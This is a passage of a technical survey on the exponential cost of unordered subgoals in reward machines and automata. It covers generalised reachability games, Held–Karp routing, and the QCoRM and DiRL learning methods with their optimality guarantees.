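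Levina and colleagues object that a first-order machine has only one state for any number of unordered subtasks, so it gives the agent no guidance on completing them. This affects training, because Ardon and colleagues give the agent extra reward for getting closer to the accepting state within the machine. In a subset automaton, every new checkpoint moves the agent one step closer. In the first-order machine, the distance stays the same until the agent has visited the last yellow checkpoint, so the earlier ones bring no extra reward. The agent can see from the bits which checkpoints it has visited, but it has to learn for itself that visiting more of them is progress.

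### Agendas and coupled states

Agenda reward machines, also from the 2025 paper by Levina and colleagues, have a state for each stage of the task, labelled ⟨d, T, x⟩. The depth d is the distance from the machine's initial state. The agenda T is the set of remaining subtasks. The current objective x is either one event, such as reaching the station, or T itself, which means any remaining subtask is acceptable. States with the same label merge.

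With two boxes, the unfolded machine has two states for carrying the last box to the station, one for each order in which the robot may have collected the boxes. Both have depth 3, an empty agenda and the station as their objective, so they merge into ⟨3, {}, station⟩. Depth matters when a task repeats an event. If the robot must reach a, then b, then a again, the two visits to a have the same objective and an empty agenda, but their depths, 0 and 2, distinguish them. In the collection task, depth is redundant because it always equals the number of completed items.

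A coupled reward machine splits each state that represents a whole agenda of remaining subtasks into one state per subtask. The state with agenda {1,2} becomes two coupled states, one for fetching box 1 next and one for fetching box 2 next. The agent is in both at once, and the subtask it completes first determines which transition it takes.

The table counts working states. Its second row assumes that the unfolding keeps every completion order separate, as it does for two boxes.

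| Machine | Collect 3 items | Deliver 3 boxes | Collect 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unfolded by order | 10 | 25 | 6,235,301 |
| Agenda | 7 | 14 | 1,023 |
| Coupled | 12 | 19 | 5,120 |

For the collection task, an agenda machine is the same as the subset automaton, since the remaining items determine the completed ones. Merging removes the growth with the number of orders but leaves a label for every possible remaining set. Coupling makes the machine even larger. It has 12 states for three items, corresponding to the 12 edges of the cube, and n × 2^(n−1) states for n items.

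Coupling gives each state a single objective, so all states with the same objective can share one policy. "Fetch item 3" needs only one set of learned values, whichever other items remain. On the 100-cell grid with four moves, ten items take 10 × 400 = 4,000 such values, compared with 409,600 for the flat automaton. QCoRM, the learning algorithm that Levina and colleagues designed for these machines, also stores an estimate for each coupled state of the steps left in the task. In their two-box example, the estimates are 12 if the robot fetches box 1 first and 10 if it fetches box 2 first, so it fetches box 2 first.

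The exponential growth remains in these estimates, whose number roughly doubles with each new item. For ten items there are 5,120 estimates, about as many as the values for the shared policies. For twenty items there are 10,485,760 estimates, while the policies take 8,000 values. That number of estimates is a fortieth of the 419 million values that the flat automaton would require.

Agenda labels also help other learning methods. One common method takes each real move and works out what would have happened in every other machine state, so the agent learns from many imagined experiences at once. This goes wrong when boxes disappear. After the robot has taken box 1, entering its cell produces no event, so the agent would learn from an imagined experience in which box 1 remains that the cell is empty. The agenda shows which machine states are still possible, so the learner can skip the others.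 Levina and colleagues found that this method learned the box task faster with agenda machines than with unfolded ones.

### Machines built from every plan

Software can also generate a reward machine from a description of what the robot's actions do. A planning domain lists facts, such as "has wood", and high-level actions with their preconditions and effects. A partial-order plan is a set of these actions with constraints on their order. To build an iron bridge, for example, a robot must get wood and iron, in either order, before it uses the factory.

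In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues turn one partial-order plan into a reward machine with a state for every subset of the plan's actions. Ordering constraints make some subsets unreachable. The iron-bridge plan has three actions and therefore eight subsets, but only five are reachable because the factory action must come last. A plan to collect n items in any order has no such constraints, so all 2^n subsets are reachable.

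A machine based on a single plan may rule out a better plan. The robot could also build a rope bridge from wood and grass, which is quicker if grass is nearby. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues therefore build a machine from the set of all partial-order plans for a goal (*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, 2024). Their algorithm works backwards from the goal. It picks a precondition that no action in the plan yet provides, tries every action that could provide it, and adds constraints wherever one action would undo what another needs. It then lists every order of actions that each finished plan allows.

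Each state of the resulting machine is a history, the sequence of planning states that the agent has passed through so far. The machine changes state only if the extended sequence is a prefix of one of the listed orders. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The bridge task has two partial-order plans, which allow four orders, and the machine has nine states. Merging histories that leave the agent with the same materials would reduce this to seven, since "wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood" leave the same work to do.

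Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because it can follow whatever the single plan allows. They also prove that the best policy under this machine reaches the goal in the fewest possible moves if the planning domain is "adequate", meaning that some fastest route passes through the events of one of the plans in an order that plan permits. If the domain left out grass, it would not be adequate on maps where the rope bridge is faster.

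They tested the machines on ten maps of 41 × 41 cells for each of three crafting tasks, with 10 million training steps per agent. Agents with the permissive machine earned more reward than the typical agent with a single-plan machine but took longer to learn, especially in the task with the most plans. On one map, the permissive agent finished in 60 moves, while agents restricted to one plan took 60 or 63 moves or never learned to finish. The permissive agent only matched the best single plan there, but nobody had to know in advance which plan was best.

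For unordered subgoals, this construction increases the number of states. A single plan with no constraints already allows all n! orders, so considering every plan adds no freedom. But keeping a state for each history means keeping one for each sequence of distinct items, so ten items need 6,235,302 states, including the goal, instead of 1,024. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that the number of plans can be exponential in the number of actions and suggest sampling a varied selection instead.

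### Where the memory goes

The table shows what tracks the collected items in each design when the items are distinct and the robot can take them in any order.

| Design | What remembers the items | What the learner faces |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric machine, used directly | the environment state, or a labelling function with its own memory | up to 2^n versions of each cell if the agent can see the memory, ambiguous states if it cannot |
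| Counting automaton | n counters | a table with 2^n counter combinations |
| First-order machine | the observation buffer | n extra input bits with 2^n combinations |
| Agenda machine | the machine's state | a table with 2^n − 1 working states for each cell |
| Coupled machine | the machine's states | n shared policies and n × 2^(n−1) estimates |
| Maximally permissive machine | the machine's state, including the order | a table with more than 2^n states for each cell, from n = 3 |

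The labelling function depends only on the current move, so on a grid whose items never run out, it cannot distinguish a first visit from a repeat. Moving the memory into this function so that it outputs "went down" correctly would require one bit per item, which amounts to running the n two-state automata inside it.

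## The view that the exponential belongs to the task and not to the notation

On the fourth view, no notation can remove the 2^n combinations, because some unordered tasks are hard to plan for however the user writes them down. The main evidence comes from games in which one player tries to visit several targets and an opponent tries to prevent it. But the same research also shows that if each item has only one location and any successful route will do, a controller with n memory states is enough for a task whose automaton has 2^n states.

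### Games with several targets

*The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games* (Fijalkow and Horn, 2010) and *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) study a game in which two players, Eve and Adam, move a token along the arrows of a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow whenever the token is there. The game has k target sets, F_1 to F_k, each containing one or more vertices. Eve wins if the token visits at least one vertex from every set, in any order. Otherwise Adam wins.

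Eve represents the robot, and Adam represents the worst-case behavior of everything the robot cannot control. If the proposition p_i is true exactly at the vertices in F_i, Eve's task is F p1 ∧ … ∧ F pk. A target set with one vertex corresponds to an item kept in a single cell, and one with three vertices corresponds to an item kept in three cells, any of which will do.

With one target set, a program can solve the game by working backwards from the target vertices, as synthesis programs do from accepting states. Each round adds Eve's vertices that have at least one arrow into the current set and Adam's vertices whose arrows all lead into it. The final set, called the attractor, contains every vertex from which Eve can force a visit to the target, so she wins if the start vertex is in it. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

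For k target sets, Fijalkow and Horn take the product of the graph and the subset automaton. Eve then has a single target set, the pairs whose subset is full, so one attractor computation solves the game. This takes 2^k times as long as solving a game with one target set. The product also shows that Eve needs at most 2^k − 1 memory states, one for each subset except the full one, since she has already won when the subset is full.

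### A game that needs 2^k − 1 memory states

In some games Eve cannot manage with fewer. Both papers prove this with a game shaped like a flower, which has a central vertex and k petals. Adam controls the centre and chooses a petal. In petal i, Eve has two options:

- visit a vertex that belongs only to F_i, then return to the centre;
- visit a vertex that belongs to every target set except F_i, and end the game there.

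Eve wins by returning to the centre the first time Adam chooses a petal and ending the game the first time he repeats one. When she ends the game in petal i, she has already visited F_i, and her last move visits every other target set. If Adam doesn't repeat a petal in the first k rounds, she has visited every target set by then.

To follow this strategy, Eve must remember which petals Adam has already chosen. Suppose she uses some other strategy with fewer than 2^k − 1 memory states. For each memory state m, let S_m contain each petal in which she would end the game if Adam chose it next. The set of petals has 2^k − 1 proper subsets, so some proper subset X differs from every S_m.

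Adam can now win. Whenever the token is at the centre and Eve is in memory state m, he chooses a petal in exactly one of X and S_m, which exists because the two sets differ. If the petal is in X, Eve returns to the centre, having visited a target in X. If it is in S_m, she ends the game. All her earlier visits were to targets in X, and this petal is not in X, so she has missed its target. If she never ends the game, she visits only targets in X and misses at least one.

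For example, suppose there are three petals and Eve remembers only the last one Adam chose, ending the game if he chooses it twice in a row. Her four memory states have the ending sets ∅, {1}, {2} and {3}. Adam can take X = {1,2} and alternate between petals 1 and 2 forever, so Eve never visits F_3.

The flower with k petals has only 3k + 1 vertices. With ten petals, it has 31 vertices and Eve needs 1,023 memory states. With twenty, it has 61 vertices and she needs 1,048,575.

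Rewriting the task automaton cannot avoid this bound, because the proof holds for any kind of memory Eve might use, including memory that depends on every move and not just on the labels that a task automaton reads. A hierarchy, a set of counters or a buffer would also have to reach at least 2^k − 1 different configurations.

However, the memory bound counts configurations. It shows that the robot must distinguish exponentially many situations, but not that its controller needs a long description. For example, Eve can play the flower game with the k bits of a factored automaton and one short rule, which is to end the game in petal i if bit i is already 1.

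Adam can also need exponential memory, though less than Eve. He is never worse off when Eve has visited fewer targets, so he can treat some sets of visited targets as if they were larger. With k target sets, he needs at most as many memory states as there are subsets of size k/2, rounded down, which is 252 for k = 10. One game with three target sets reaches this bound. Eve visits one target, Adam then sends the token to a target, and Eve finally visits one more. Adam wins only if he repeats Eve's first choice, so he needs three memory states.

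### Satisfiability as a route problem

The stronger evidence for this view concerns computing a plan, and it doesn't require an opponent. Fijalkow and Horn show that planning for several targets is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a formula true. The formula is a conjunction of clauses, and each clause is a disjunction of variables or their negations. Take the formula

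(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z).

The matching graph has three forks in a row. At the first fork, Eve goes to vertex x or vertex ¬x, and both lead to the second fork. The second offers y or ¬y, and the third offers z or ¬z. Eve can never go back. The graph has ten vertices, including one at the end, and eight paths, one for each assignment of values to the variables. Each clause becomes a target set containing the vertices that would make it true.

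| Target set | Vertices | Visited on the path x, ¬y, ¬z | Visited on the path x, y, ¬z |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_1 | x, y, z | x | x, y |
| F_2 | ¬x, ¬y, z | ¬y | none |
| F_3 | x, ¬y, ¬z | x, ¬y, ¬z | x, ¬z |
| F_4 | ¬x, y, ¬z | ¬z | y, ¬z |

The first path visits all four target sets, so setting x to true and y and z to false satisfies the formula. The second path misses F_2, so its assignment makes the second clause false. Four of the eight paths visit all four sets.

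The same construction works for any formula of this kind, and the graph grows linearly with the formula. The one-player game is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The game is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. If Eve can win, she can do so within k × |V| moves, where |V| is the number of vertices, and a program can check a path of that length in polynomial time.

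The task here is an ordinary conjunction of four reach goals. If a program could translate every such conjunction into a compact machine in polynomial time, and a planner could then find a route in time polynomial in the size of the machine and the graph, together they would solve satisfiability in polynomial time and prove P = NP. Unless P = NP, then, no notation lets both steps run in polynomial time for every task. Writing out the flat automaton takes a long time, and planning over the factored one may too.

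The hardness depends on choices that Eve cannot undo. On a grid where the robot can reverse every move, it can collect all the items if and only if a hazard-free path connects each item to the start.

### Adding the opponent

With an opponent, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. It contains NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would yield one for every problem in the class. The proof uses the same row of forks but gives some of them to Adam. The graph then represents a quantified formula, in which Eve chooses values for the variables marked "there exists" (∃) and Adam for those marked "for all" (∀).

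Fijalkow and Horn give the example

∀x ∃y ∀z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z).

Adam controls the first and third forks and Eve controls the second. She wins by going to ¬y, which belongs to both target sets. If the second clause were (y ∨ z) instead, Adam would win by going to ¬x, which would force Eve to go to ¬y to satisfy the first clause, and then going to ¬z, which would make the second clause false.

Bose and colleagues show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every target set has exactly three vertices and the graph has no cycles. But the problem is easy if Adam controls every vertex. He needs to avoid only one target set, so a program can check each attractor separately.

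None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis stated that satisfiability with three variables per clause (3SAT) takes time exponential in the number of variables. NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness come from translations between problems, and the memory bound comes from a counting argument. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time for n variables as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

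Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older, weaker one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Their rule for transferring such bounds applies to the row of forks, where the number of target sets equals the number of clauses. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm solves the one-player game in time 2^O(k^0.99) times a polynomial in the input size. Tracking subsets, with its factor of 2^k, would then be close to optimal. However, the hypothesis is a conjecture, unlike the hardness results.

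### Targets with a single location

If every target set contains one vertex, a program can find the winner in polynomial time, even with an opponent. Let t_i be the only vertex in F_i and A_i its attractor. The program computes all k attractors and then makes two checks:

- for every two targets, at least one lies in the attractor of the other, so Eve can force a move from one of them to the other;
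- the start vertex lies in every attractor.

If both checks succeed, Eve can visit the targets in a fixed order, starting with the one whose attractor is smallest. From each target, she can force a visit to the next. If the first check fails for t_i and t_j, Adam waits until the token reaches one of them and then keeps it away from the other forever. If the second check fails, he can avoid one of the targets from the beginning.

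Bose and colleagues show why the order matters with a game in which Eve starts between target 1 and target 2. She can return from target 1 but not from target 2. The attractor of target 1 contains the start and target 1, while the attractor of target 2 contains all three vertices. Target 1 has the smaller attractor, so Eve must visit it first.

Eve only has to remember which target she is heading for, so k memory states are enough. For twenty items, the controller has 20 memory states and the smallest DFA has 1,048,576. The automaton is larger because it must classify every possible trace correctly, including traces this controller never produces, while the controller only has to produce successful ones. If the controller passes over item 3 on the way to item 1, it ignores the event and visits item 3 again later.

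The running time also stays low if only a few targets have several locations. Suppose r of the k target sets contain more than one vertex. Bose and colleagues track subsets of only those r targets and visit the others in a fixed order, which takes time at most proportional to k × 2^r times the number of arrows. If 17 of 20 items have one location and the other three have several, the program needs 2^3 = 8 subset states instead of 2^20.

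The table summarises the results by the number of locations per target. The last column gives the memory Eve may need in a two-player game that she can win.

| Locations per target | One player | Two players | Eve's memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time | k |
| at most 2 | polynomial time | unknown | at least 2^(⌊k/2⌋+1) − 1 |
| at most 3 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | at least 2^(⌊k/2⌋+1) − 1 |
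| any number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2^k − 1 |

With two locations per target and no opponent, Eve has to choose one location for each target so that a single path connects all her choices. Such a path exists if, for every two chosen locations, the graph has a path from one to the other. Each condition therefore involves at most two choices, so the problem is a case of satisfiability with two variables per clause, which can be solved in polynomial time. With three locations per target, the clauses have three variables again.

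A user may also want the robot to collect as many items as possible when it can't guarantee all of them. Bose and colleagues prove that finding the largest number of targets Eve can guarantee is coNP-hard, even if every target has one location. (A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment.) The problem is hard because Adam's moves may determine which targets she visits. If she has to name the targets in advance, it can again be solved in polynomial time.

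### The shortest route

The fixed-order controller shows that the task is feasible, but it may take a long route. Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) on a grid without walls, with item 1 at (2,0), item 2 at (0,3) and item 3 at (2,2). Collecting the items in numerical order takes 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 moves, while the order 1, 3, 2 takes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

Finding the shortest route through n locations is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard and in its usual form also requires a return to the start. Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published the standard exact algorithm in the early 1960s. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as storing the shortest path from a fixed start for each set of visited locations and each endpoint. These combinations of set and endpoint are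 the pairs of subset state and location that occur in the product when the robot has just reached an item.

Let C(S, j) be the length of the shortest route that starts at the robot's position, visits the items in S and ends at item j. Let d(i, j) be the distance from item i to item j. If j is the only item in S, then C(S, j) is the distance from the start to j. Otherwise,

C(S, j) = min over i in S, i ≠ j, of [C(S without j, i) + d(i, j)].

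The formula covers every item i that the robot could have visited just before j. It doesn't need the order of the earlier items because, as *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) explains, the first part of an optimal tour must be optimal too. If a shorter route visited the same items and ended in the same place, substituting it would shorten the whole tour.

For the three items on the grid, the algorithm fills in 12 values, one for each edge of the cube of subset states.

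| Visited items | Ending at item 1 | Ending at item 2 | Ending at item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | – | – |
| {2} | – | 3 | – |
| {3} | – | – | 4 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 7 | – |
| {1,3} | 6 | – | 4 |
| {2,3} | – | 7 | 6 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The smallest value in the last row is 7, for routes that end at item 2. It comes from C({1,3}, 3) + d(3, 2) = 4 + 3.

The Held–Karp algorithm takes O(n² 2^n) time. For ten items, it stores 10 × 2^9 = 5,120 values and computes 10 × 9 × 2^8 = 23,040 sums, whereas checking every order separately would mean comparing 3,628,800 routes. The coupled reward machine of Levina and colleagues has as many states as the algorithm has stored values. For twenty items, the algorithm stores 10,485,760 values and computes about 100 million sums.

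Once the program has found the best order, the controller again needs only n memory states. Without an opponent or chance events, only the search for the shortest route is exponential. A learning agent faces the same problem when it receives a discounted reward for completing the task, because the best policy is then the one that finishes in the fewest moves.

### Faster exact algorithms

More than sixty years later, no algorithm for ordinary computers is known to solve the general problem in time c^n for any c below 2, even ignoring polynomial factors. *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026) confirms this as of November 2026 and presents a quantum algorithm that takes about 1.70961^n steps, down from the 2019 quantum record of 1.7274^n. For ordinary computers, *TSP Escapes the O(2^n n^2) Curse* (2024) divides the Held–Karp running time by 2^Ω(√(log n)), but this factor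 grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, so the base remains 2.

Some special cases can be solved faster. Fang and colleagues give an algorithm that takes about 1.957^n steps on bipartite graphs, in which the locations form two groups and every road joins one group to the other. *Breaking the 2^n barrier for directed hamiltonicity* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes about 1.9133^n steps to decide, ignoring distances, whether a graph with one-way roads has a tour that visits every location exactly once.

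Using a theorem from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Wu and Wang count such tours on sparse graphs in subexponential time in *Counting Feedback Vertex Sets of All Sizes in Subexponential Time, Conditionally* (2026). This result is difficult to extend to problems whose solutions must satisfy a global condition. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of solutions that must be connected. A natural formula for connectedness needs about n log n variables, and with that many the new algorithms no longer run in subexponential time.

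A tropical circuit computes using only addition and minimum, the two operations in the Held–Karp formula. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) cites a 1982 proof that no tropical circuit improves on the Held–Karp algorithm's 2^n growth. The proof does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, but it does not apply to algorithms that use other operations.

Memory is often a more serious limit than time, since Held–Karp also stores about 2^n values. According to *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (2026), the fastest known algorithm with only polynomial memory takes about 4^n steps. Methods between these two run the Held–Karp formula on a limited family of subsets, which covers only some visiting orders, then reuse the memory for another family until they have covered every order. Grouping subgoals in a hierarchy restricts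 the subsets in a similar way, but it permanently excludes the other orders.

These limits apply to arbitrary distances, and planning on a robot's map may be easier. Brunner and colleagues list a reduction from 3SAT to the problem of finding a tour through every free cell of a grid with walls, so exact planning remains NP-hard there. But under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, that reduction rules out only algorithms that take 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) time on a two-dimensional grid, so algorithms much faster than 2^n could still exist.

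### Chance in place of an opponent

Reinforcement learning usually models uncertainty as chance, not as an opponent. For MDPs, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) prove in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether some policy visits every target set with probability 1 is also PSPACE-complete, and that such a policy may need exponential memory.

The row of forks shows why the hardness carries over. Suppose each of Adam's choices is replaced by a coin toss. The graph has no cycles, so every sequence of tosses has a positive probability. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 must therefore succeed for every sequence, just as Eve must succeed against every choice by Adam.

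The flower game, however, becomes easy if chance picks the petals. Eve can return to the centre every time, and with probability 1 every petal eventually comes up, so she needs only one memory state. Exponential memory can still be necessary for other tasks. A robot passes through m rooms, and in each room a coin toss determines which of two items it receives. It then passes m shelves, one for each room, and can take one of the same two items from each. To collect all 2m items, it must take from each shelf the item it did not receive in the matching room. When it reaches the first shelf, any of 2^m combinations of tosses may have occurred, and each requires a different set of choices. The robot therefore needs at least 2^m memory states, which is 1,024 for ten rooms. Bose and colleagues use a similar game, with Adam making the first choices, for their bound on targets with two locations.

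The fixed-order method for single locations also works when outcomes are random. If a policy visits two locations with probability 1, it has a positive probability of reaching one of them first. From there, it must still reach the other with probability 1. A program can therefore order the locations as before, replacing "can force a visit" with "can reach with probability 1".

Randour and colleagues also allow a separate probability for each target, such as at least 90% for item 1 and 50% for item 2. Their method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in the number of targets. Some of these tasks require a randomized policy. For example, if a robot can enter only one of two one-way corridors and must reach the item in each with probability at least one half, it has to choose each corridor with probability one half.

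Two restrictions make the problem easier. If the target sets are nested, so that each contains the next, a polynomial-time algorithm exists even with separate probabilities. If the robot can never leave a target after reaching it, the policy needs no memory, because the robot has not visited any target before then.

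## Whether training on separate subgoals gives up optimal behaviour

A robot that must collect ten items can learn one policy for each subgoal, ten in all, instead of one for each of the 1,024 subset states. Its route may then be longer than necessary, because it may complete the subgoals in a bad order or complete one of them in a way that makes the rest harder.

### Bad orders and bad arrivals

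Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a line, with targets at 2, -3 and 9. If it always goes to the nearest remaining target, it visits 2, then -3, then 9, which takes 2 + 5 + 12 = 19 steps. The best order is -3, 2, 9, which takes 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 steps. The robot walks straight to each target in both cases, so choosing a better order removes the 4 extra steps without retraining any policy.

A policy that completes one subgoal in a bad position for the next is harder to fix. Suppose a robot needs a cup and a plate, in either order, and stands between two doors. The left door is one move away and leads to a fork, with a cup two moves along one branch and a plate two moves along the other. The right door leads to a straight corridor, with a cup four moves from the robot and a plate one move beyond the cup.

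| What the robot needs | Steps if it goes left | Steps if it goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 3 | 4 |
| Plate only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 7 | 5 |

A policy trained only to fetch a cup goes left, and so does one trained only to fetch a plate. With these two policies, the robot takes seven steps to fetch both items, whichever it fetches first, but the best route takes five.

This kind of loss can occur only if the robot can complete the same subgoal in at least two different states. If each item has only one location and the state is just the robot's cell, fetching a given item always leaves the robot in the same state. In a continuous environment, the state can differ even at a single location, because the robot can arrive at different speeds.

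An agent can complete one subgoal in a way that makes the rest of the task impossible. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, give the example of a room that locks when the agent enters it to complete its first subgoal, so it can't reach the second. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, tested a similar case with one-way conveyor belts leading to different rooms. The agent had to pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task, with each equally likely. An agent that considers only the parcel has to guess which room to enter, so it succeeds at most half the time. Their policy, which considers the whole task, quickly learned to choose correctly.

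The two losses can be measured separately. Let T be the number of steps the robot takes, T_sep the number it would take if it used the separately trained policies in their best order, and T* the fewest steps possible. Then

T − T* = (T − T_sep) + (T_sep − T*).

The first bracket is the loss from order, which is 4 on the line and 0 with the two doors. The second is the loss from arrivals, which is 0 on the line and 2 with the two doors.

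### Recursive and global optimality

A set of policies is recursively optimal if each one is best for its own subtask, given the policies it calls. At the top level, this means choosing the best order in which to run the low-level policies, without changing them. A policy is globally optimal if no other policy for the whole task does better. In the two-door task, the seven-step route is recursively optimal and the five-step route is globally optimal.

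Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method for reward machines uses options, which are policies for subtasks with rules for when they end. A hierarchy of reward machines can likewise treat each call as an option. Because each option learns to finish its own subtask, this approach can generally guarantee at most recursive optimality. Levina and colleagues make the same point about hierarchies, whose machines learn in isolation.

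*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, a planner that also trains a policy for each step. DiRL turns the task into a graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks. It processes vertices in order of their distance from the initial vertex, training a policy for each edge that leaves the current vertex. Training begins from the states that the earlier policies actually reach. An edge whose policy succeeds with probability P has length −log P, so the shortest path has the highest product of success probabilities.

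Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the policy DiRL finds succeeds with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the cost of its path. This bound doesn't limit how much better another policy could be. Suppose one way of completing the first subgoal always works but leaves a 50% chance of completing the second. Another works 90% of the time, after which the second subgoal is certain. DiRL trains the policy for the first subgoal to complete it as often as possible, so it chooses the first way and completes the task 50% of the time instead of 90%.

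DiRL also does not account for the length of the route unless the user builds a time limit into the task. On the line with three targets, every order succeeds with probability 1 and has cost 0, so DiRL ranks a 15-step route and a 19-step route equally.

In experiments with up to five consecutive stages in a building of 16 rooms, the amount of training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. But its specification language can join tasks only with "then" and "or", not with "and". A user who writes ten unordered items as a tree of choices needs 9,864,100 "achieve" clauses, one for every non-empty sequence of distinct items.

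### A reward that depends on the whole episode

QCoRM, the learning algorithm for coupled reward machines, is designed to achieve global optimality while keeping one low-level policy per subgoal. It usually chooses the next subgoal using a table of estimated steps to the end of the task, but sometimes tries another at random. After each episode, it moves the estimates for the machine states it visited slightly towards the number of steps observed.

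The low-level policies learn by Q-learning, and each move updates the policies for all remaining subgoals at once. To prevent bad arrivals, QCoRM waits until the episode ends before it decides how much to reward each completed subgoal. If ordinary moves have no cost, the reward for subgoal τ is

R = 1 if δ = 0, and R = γ^(δ+1) otherwise,

where γ is the discount factor and

δ = max(B_τ − K_τ, K − B).

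K is the length of the episode and K_τ is the number of steps spent on τ. B and B_τ are running estimates of K and K_τ for the best episodes. The reward falls if the episode was too long, or if the agent completed the subgoal faster than in the best episodes. In tasks where moves are penalised, the formula includes a further penalty.

Suppose QCoRM has learned that the best episode in the two-door task takes five steps, four of them to reach the cup. With γ = 0.9, going left gives δ = max(4 − 3, 7 − 5) = 2 and a reward of 0.9^3 = 0.729. The reward arrives on the third move, so going left is worth 0.9^2 × 0.729 = 0.59. Going right earns the full reward on the fourth move and is worth 0.9^3 = 0.729. With a fixed reward of 1, going left would be worth 0.81, and the cup policy would choose it.

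### How QCoRM performed

Levina and colleagues tested QCoRM in four domains, with ten random seeds and a limit of one million steps per run. They compared it with DiRL and three methods for reward machines: plain Q-learning, options, and counterfactual learning, which uses each move to update every machine state.

| Domain | Task sizes | QCoRM | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, a 10 × 10 grid | 2–8 boxes | optimal with 2 and 8 boxes | options fastest with 2 but failed with 8; DiRL suboptimal with 2 and failed with 8 |
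| Office, a grid with walls | coffee for 2–6 offices | ahead of counterfactual learning | options suboptimal; DiRL converged with 3 offices but failed with 6 |
| Water, moving balls | 2–5 balls | fastest | options and DiRL suboptimal |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot | 3 or 4 positions | slower at first with 3, the only success with 4 | plain Q-learning and DiRL failed on both |

Counterfactual learning came second in the first three domains. QCoRM's running time grew linearly with the number of subgoals, while the running times of counterfactual learning and options grew exponentially.

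Delivery says little about finding a good order. The robot carries one box at a time, so every trip after the first starts and ends at the station. If d is the distance between two places and no box lies in the way of another, the total number of steps is

d(start, first box) − d(first box, station) + twice the sum of all distances from the boxes to the station.

Only the choice of the first box matters, so with eight boxes the robot has to compare eight options instead of 40,320 orders. Each box also has just one location, so the robot cannot choose a bad place to reach it.

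Water and HalfCheetah are better tests because the agent's speed when it reaches a subgoal affects the rest of the task. Levina and colleagues repeated these experiments with a fixed reward for each subgoal instead of the episode-based one. In Water, this version converged to worse policies with both three and five balls. In HalfCheetah, the robot learned to reach the leftmost position without slowing down, which made the rest of the task take longer. These results show that reaching a subgoal at the wrong speed worsens performance on the whole task, and that the episode-based reward reduces this loss.

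The ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes, although six boxes have only 2^6 = 64 subsets. The software had unfolded these machines by completion order, which gives 3,193 working states for six boxes, compared with 126 for an agenda machine. On a 100-cell grid with four moves, 3,193 states still require only about 1.3 million learned values, or 10 megabytes at eight bytes each. Even if the environment state recorded which boxes were left, the values would take less than a gigabyte, and each run had 16 gigabytes of memory. Levina and colleagues do not explain what filled the memory, but the way the software stores its tables is a likely cause.

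The failure does not show that 2^n states are too many at this scale. With eight boxes, unfolding by order gives 178,881 working states, but the agenda machine has 510, and counterfactual learning could still use that machine. QCoRM's table of step estimates has only 1,279 entries for eight boxes, so the experiments stop long before the table's exponential growth matters.

### Whether QCoRM is globally optimal

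Levina and colleagues state that their reward preserves the global optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning. However, each low-level policy receives only the environment state and its own subgoal, not information about which other subgoals remain.

This is enough if the environment is deterministic and the start is fixed, as the robot's starting position was in all their experiments. An optimal episode is then a single path with one segment per subgoal. The agent pursues each subgoal once, with one particular set of subgoals remaining, so the policy for that subgoal only has to reproduce one segment. The station in Delivery is an exception because the robot returns to it after every box, but the station has only one location, so the shortest path to it is always right.

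Even then, the agent has to find the best episode first. Suppose it has only ever gone left in the two-door task, so it estimates seven steps for the episode and three to reach the cup. Both doors then give a final reward of 1, and going left is worth more (0.81 against 0.729). The proof assumes that completing each subgoal faster makes the whole episode shorter, but here, reducing the trip to the cup from four steps to three lengthens the episode from five steps to seven.

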